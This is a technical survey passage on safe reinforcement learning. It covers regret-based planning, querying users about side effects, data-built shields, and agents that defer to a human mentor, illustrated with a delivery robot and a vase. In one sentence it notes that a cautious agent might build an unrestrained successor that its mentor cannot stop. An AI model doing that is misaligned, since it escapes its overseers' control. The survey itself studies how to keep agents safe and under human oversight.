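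The choice of criterion matters when harm is irreversible. In the example with two rewards, the largest regret is 8 for the short route and 2 for the long one. A robot that takes the short route on a fifth of its trips has a regret of 1.6 under either reward, and no other policy has a lower largest regret. Minimising the largest regret therefore makes the robot break the vase on 20% of trips, to limit the time it wastes if nobody cares about the vase. If the robot instead maximises the worst-case return or the smallest gain over the trusted policy, it takes the long route every time.

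Finding the policy with the least regret is NP-hard. In Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, the planner first collects every policy that is optimal for at least one possible reward, because only these can serve as the best alternative. The cost depends mainly on how many separate numbers in the reward are uncertain. In random worlds with 64 states, the averages were as follows:

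| Uncertain numbers in the reward | Policies to consider | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

Computers are faster now, but the growth is still discouraging for work on side effects, where people might care about hundreds of things. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier's planner keeps only part of the collection and revises that part as people answer questions about what they want.

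### Asking before changing something

A few well-chosen questions can make most of this caution unnecessary. Regan and Boutilier (2012) use yes-or-no questions about whether the reward for an action in a given state is at least some amount. Each answer halves the range of possible values for that reward. The program asks about rewards that are very uncertain and that its current policy or the best alternative would often collect.

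In simulations, the method found good policies without learning most of what people want. In random worlds with 50 unknown rewards, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, with about two thirds of the original uncertainty remaining. In a simulation of allocating computing resources, with 900 combinations of state and action, regret fell almost to zero after the method had asked about only 12% of them.

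*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) applies the idea to side effects. It describes the world by features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean, and classifies each as free to change, locked or unknown. The robot treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise, and plans the best route on which no locked or unknown feature ever changes.

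The robot asks only about features that could affect its plan. In one example, it has to turn off a switch. The fastest path dirties a carpet, and the others involve opening a door and perhaps moving one of two boxes. To find which features to ask about, the robot first plans as if it were allowed to change every feature it is unsure about, and notes what the plan would change. It then forbids various combinations of those changes and plans again, until no new changes turn up. None of these plans involves a third box or another door, so the robot doesn't ask about them.

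Zhang and colleagues let the robot ask the user one question about at most $k$ features. The robot picks the question with the smallest regret, meaning the most by which another question of the same size could have turned out better. In the example, asking only about a box would be pointless because the robot also needs permission to open the door behind it.

They tested the method on 1,500 random layouts of ten carpets in a small grid. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search in much less time. Its advantage over a simpler, greedy method was largest when ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four. When the question could cover nearly all the carpets, any method did well.

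A poorly chosen question may lead the robot to take a longer route, but it can't make the robot less safe, because the robot still changes only what the user has allowed. This restriction is a stronger protection than a bonus or a penalty, which enough reward can outweigh. It also applies whether or not a change is reversible, so the robot may break eggs if the user agrees but may not move a chair if the user objects.

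The strictness causes trouble when other people change the environment. If a colleague opens a locked door, the world no longer matches its initial state, and the robot may have no permitted plan left. Sometimes there is none even at the start, because every path changes something. In that case, the robot in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) tries to ask about as few features as possible before it finds a permitted plan or proves that none exists. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also varies the kind of feedback requested in different parts of the environment.

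The delivery robot needs to ask only one question about the vase. It can ask this without having been warned about vases if its model has a feature for whether the vase is whole. Without that feature, it would find nothing to ask about and would take the short route.

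## Combining a safe set with a trusted policy

If the owners already know that a broken vase is unacceptable, they can close the short route and still let the robot learn from old records how to deliver faster. Galesloot and colleagues combine the two older fields by computing a shield from the same records that safe policy improvement uses, then improving the trusted policy using only the actions that the shield permits.

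### A shield built from records

The owners supply a set of unsafe states, a set of target states and a map of which transitions are possible. They don't need to know the transition probabilities, because the program estimates those from the records. If the records contain $N$ outcomes of an action, the program estimates the chance of each outcome from the counts, with some smoothing, and adds a margin on either side:

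$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}}$$

Here $\delta_T$ is the accepted chance of error $\delta$ divided by the number of possible transitions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the intervals then contain the true probabilities.

Next, the program calculates how dangerous each action could be. $W(s,a)$ is the chance of getting to a target state without entering an unsafe one, if the agent takes action $a$ now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The program uses the worst probabilities $p$ within the intervals:

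$$W(s,a) = \min_{p}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')\, \max_{a'} W(s',a')$$

A target state counts as 1 and an unsafe state as 0. The shield permits an action only if $W(s,a) > 1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is the risk the owners accept.

Suppose the delivery robot's unsafe states are those with a broken vase, and its target is the goal square with the vase intact. The robot can finish the delivery safely after any step that leaves the vase intact. We take $\delta = 0.1$ and $\theta = 0.2$, as in most of the tests by Galesloot and colleagues. We also assume 88 possible transitions and ignore the smoothing. The table gives the highest plausible chance of breaking the vase for three steps.

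| Recorded attempts | Vase broke in 5% | Vase broke in 15% | Always breaks the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24%, blocked | 34%, blocked | 100%, blocked |
| 1,000 | 11%, allowed | 21%, blocked | 100%, blocked |
| 10,000 | 7%, allowed | 17%, allowed | 100%, blocked |

The step onto the vase's square is the last kind. The map shows no transition in which the vase survives, so the short route stays forbidden no matter how much data is collected. But a shortcut that breaks the vase on 15% of trips is allowed once the data are good enough, because that is below the 20% risk the owners accepted.

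### Improving what the shield leaves open

The trusted policy may use forbidden actions, so the program shields it first. It sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and divides the removed probability equally among the permitted actions in that state. It then applies baseline bootstrapping as before, but treats forbidden actions as poorly documented, however often they appear in the records, so their probability stays at zero. The finished policy therefore never chooses them and needs no filter afterwards.

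One trusted policy uses the short route on 5% of trips and has a return of 4.2. After 1,000 episodes, the unshielded algorithm always took the short route. The shielded algorithm starts from a policy that never takes that route and has a return of about 4. It can then learn to drop the pauses, which brings the return close to 6.

There are two guarantees:

- **Safety.** With probability at least $1-\delta$, every action that the new policy uses leaves a chance of at least $1-\theta$ of reaching a target safely in the real world, provided that the agent acts as safely as possible from then on.
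- **Return.** With high probability, the new policy's return is at most a stated margin below that of the *shielded* trusted policy. The original trusted policy may have earned more.

The safety guarantee depends on the lists of states and the map being correct, and on every state having at least one action that meets the threshold. It also doesn't account for risks the agent has already taken. If dusting the table breaks the vase 10% of the time, a shield with $\theta = 0.2$ and precise estimates permits it every time, and after ten dustings the vase has only about a 35% chance of being whole.

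Dividing the removed probability equally can also introduce harm that nobody listed. Suppose the robot has four actions on the start square: step towards the vase, step towards A, pause, or knock over a lamp. The trusted policy never knocks over the lamp, but the owners haven't listed that action as unsafe. Closing the short route frees 5% of the probability, and each of the other three actions gets a third of it. The robot now has a 1.7% chance of knocking over the lamp each time it chooses an action there. More records from the old policy don't help, because they contain no cases of the robot hitting the lamp, so the algorithm keeps copying the 1.7% probability. Giving the freed probability only to actions that the trusted policy already uses would avoid this.

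### Where the shield helped

Galesloot and colleagues tested shielded versions of baseline bootstrapping and DUIPI on four simulated tasks. These were the boat near the waterfall, a slippery frozen lake the agent had to cross without falling into holes, a Pacman maze with two ghosts to get past and about 118,000 states, and randomly generated worlds of 50 states, five of which were traps. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and recorded the average return over all runs and over the worst 1%.

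The shield helped most when there was little data, and it generally improved the worst runs more than the average. In Pacman, the worst 1% of runs with the shield did better than the average run without it, at every data set size. With enough data, the shielded and unshielded methods reached similar returns. On the frozen lake, with small data sets, the shielded policy avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The safety guarantee allows this because it requires only that the goal remain reachable.

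In the random worlds, the shield did not always keep the agent out of unsafe states. With small data sets, the shielded methods' average return was slightly below zero, and since only unsafe states had negative rewards, the agent must sometimes have entered one. Many actions in these worlds carry some risk of eventually leading to a trap, and a completely safe policy may not exist. When no action in a state meets the threshold, the program permits the least dangerous action and any that are nearly as safe, and the theorem no longer applies.

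More data sometimes made the shielded trusted policy worse. As the intervals narrowed, riskier actions passed the fixed threshold.

These tests provide little evidence about side effects, because the reward already penalised every unsafe state. The shield and the reward discouraged the same outcomes, which helps explain why shielding could raise the return. For the delivery robot, the shield and the reward conflict. The safety results are also indirect, since a positive average return doesn't show that the agent never fell into a hole.

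An agent can also collect its own data while staying within a safety limit. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) sample plausible models of the environment and require each new policy to respect the limit in all of them. Their guarantee needs an initial policy that is safe under every model consistent with what the designers already know. Someone must also define the cost that the limit applies to.

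### Deferring before anything unprecedented

Without such prior knowledge, an agent can't learn safely on its own. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know which is which. It can choose correctly if it may ask somebody who knows. Several theorems therefore assume a mentor, meaning a person or trusted program that can choose an action when the agent asks.

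Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, propose something close to the 2016 suggestion. The mentor in their proposal may be "some known-safe policy we would like to improve", and they want to prevent harms that designers can't specify. They point out that robust planning is poorly suited to this. It assumes that the transition probabilities are approximately known everywhere, and learning them would require visiting the failures the planner is supposed to avoid.

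Their agent considers many world-models, which are programs that predict observations and rewards, and updates the probability of each one from experience. It takes the most probable models until together they cover a fraction $\beta$ of its belief, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them:

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu$$

At each step, the agent also samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

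Let $E$ be any event that has never happened, such as the vase breaking. Cohen and Hutter prove that

$$\Pr(\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E) \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial belief in the true world-model $\mu$.

The proof uses a second model, $\mu_E$, which is identical to the true one until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until $E$ happens, both models fit the evidence equally well, so the probability of $\mu_E$ stays at a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the true model's. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent always includes $\mu_E$ among the models it considers, so the worst-case value of causing $E$ is zero, and the agent does something else or defers to the mentor. The true model's probability may fall by bad luck, but the chance that it ever drops to a hundredth of its initial value is at most 1%.

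Suppose the initial belief in the true model is 0.1 and $c_E$ is 0.01. The robot then has at most a 1% chance of being the first to break the vase if $\beta = 0.99999$, but the formula gives no guarantee if $\beta = 0.99$. Programs that change their predictions after an unprecedented event were a weakness for KL limits, but here they make the agent cautious.

The theorem doesn't require anyone to list the vase, but it makes other assumptions. The agent's models must include the true world and the mentor's true policy, and actual rewards must always stay above some positive minimum. A program with set limits on time and memory must also be able to determine from the agent's actions and observations whether $E$ has happened. If a vase sometimes stands unseen behind a door, the agent's history may not show whether opening the door breaks it.

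The theorem also protects only against an event's first occurrence. If the mentor takes the short route on 5% of trips, breaking the vase has a precedent, and an agent rewarded only for deliveries may learn to do it more often. Pessimism can also block harmless improvements, because as $\beta$ approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action that the mentor would never take. If the mentor always pauses at a certain square, a sufficiently pessimistic robot will pause there too. The agent can still improve where the mentor's actions vary. Cohen and Hutter prove that if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, the agent eventually favours the better one, however pessimistic it is.

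In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no convergence rate for either result, and the method requires too much computation except with very simple sets of models.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the design and gives rates. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that they could fall as low as $-L$. Once it is used to good rewards, it therefore expects little gain from trying something new and sees much to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value drops to −1 or below. It also follows a randomly chosen mentor for a while at random times, to learn from what the mentor does.

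Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises $E$. If the agent's own policy causes $E$ for the $n$-th time, then

$$n \log_2^2(n+1) > L \cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}$$

for some constant $C$. When $L$ is at least $2^{K(E)+C}$, the agent is never the first to cause $E$. A larger $L$ gives protection even after an accident. If $L$ is a thousand times that minimum, the vase must have been broken 36 times before the agent's own policy can break one.

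This protection can require a lot of help. The expected number of steps on which the agent defers for safety is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

however long it runs. For an event that takes 20 bits to describe, $L$ must be at least about a million, even if we ignore $C$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an initial belief of one in a thousand in the true world, the limit is then more than 700 million steps. The random periods under a mentor come on top of this. On the schedule in the theorem, they take up about 70% of the agent's time around the millionth step and 26% around the billionth.

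Nobody can compute this agent exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments are still needed to see whether a useful balance between safety and performance exists. The agent also avoids good novel events, such as results that no mentor could achieve. It might also build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

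An agent can also decide when to ask without considering every possible world. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, describe each situation by $n$ numbers and assume that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in situation $x$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then for any two situations

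$$\big|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

In this formula, $L$ sets how quickly advice becomes unreliable as situations become less alike. The agent's chance of getting through the whole run is the product of its chances at each step.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which an agent asks for help falls to zero, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, and knowing the correct action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in another. Suppose there are 25,000 sections, $L = 1$ and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It has to guess in at least 96% of the sections and gets about half of those wrong. Each wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 100,000 chance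 of causing a catastrophe, so the agent's chance of surviving the million steps is below 1%.

The theorem rules out such worlds by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. Some versions also require the situations to vary somewhat at random. The algorithm gives each policy in the class a weight and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. At each step, it picks a policy according to these weights and checks the action that the policy proposes. If the mentor has never recommended that action in a sufficiently similar situation, the agent asks the mentor. It also asks at random times to keep the weights accurate. As the planned run gets longer, the difference between the mentor's and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe shrinks to zero, and so does the share of steps at which the agent asks.

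The 2025 paper extends this result to agents that collect rewards in a world with irreversible changes and no resets. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start, so an agent that ruins its prospects on the first step is charged for the whole run. Over $T$ steps, both the shortfall and the number of questions grow roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

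The table turns this into the share of steps that need a question, ignoring constant factors.

| Numbers describing the situation | Run of a million steps | Run of a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 40 | 84% | 78% |

Describing the positions of twenty objects on a floor already takes forty numbers. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest an initial set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

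This theorem's most useful feature for side effects is that the agent never sees a reward. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so the limit on the shortfall holds for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, including one that takes the vase into account. Safe policy improvement doesn't guarantee this. However, the agent aims only to match its mentor, so if the mentor is the cautious program, the robot learns to pause as well.

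The limit also allows some damage. If the true reward is 1 per step while the vase is whole, allowing a 3% shortfall over a million steps would permit a 3% chance that the robot breaks the vase at the start. With forty numbers, the limit would permit an 84% chance.

Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy that goes further in worlds with finitely many states. The agent can become optimal even if the mentor is not, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. A mentor who never broke the vase and occasionally skipped the pauses would meet this condition, if the long route is the best one under the true reward. But the agent's losses can grow in proportion to the number of states, and the agent must start with a finite list of possible worlds that includes the real one.

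The 2024 and 2025 algorithms have no such list, but they must measure how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. Suppose the mentor drives straight ahead in an empty room but goes around a vase in its way. If the similarity measure ignores the vase, the robot treats the two rooms as the same and may drive straight ahead without asking the mentor.
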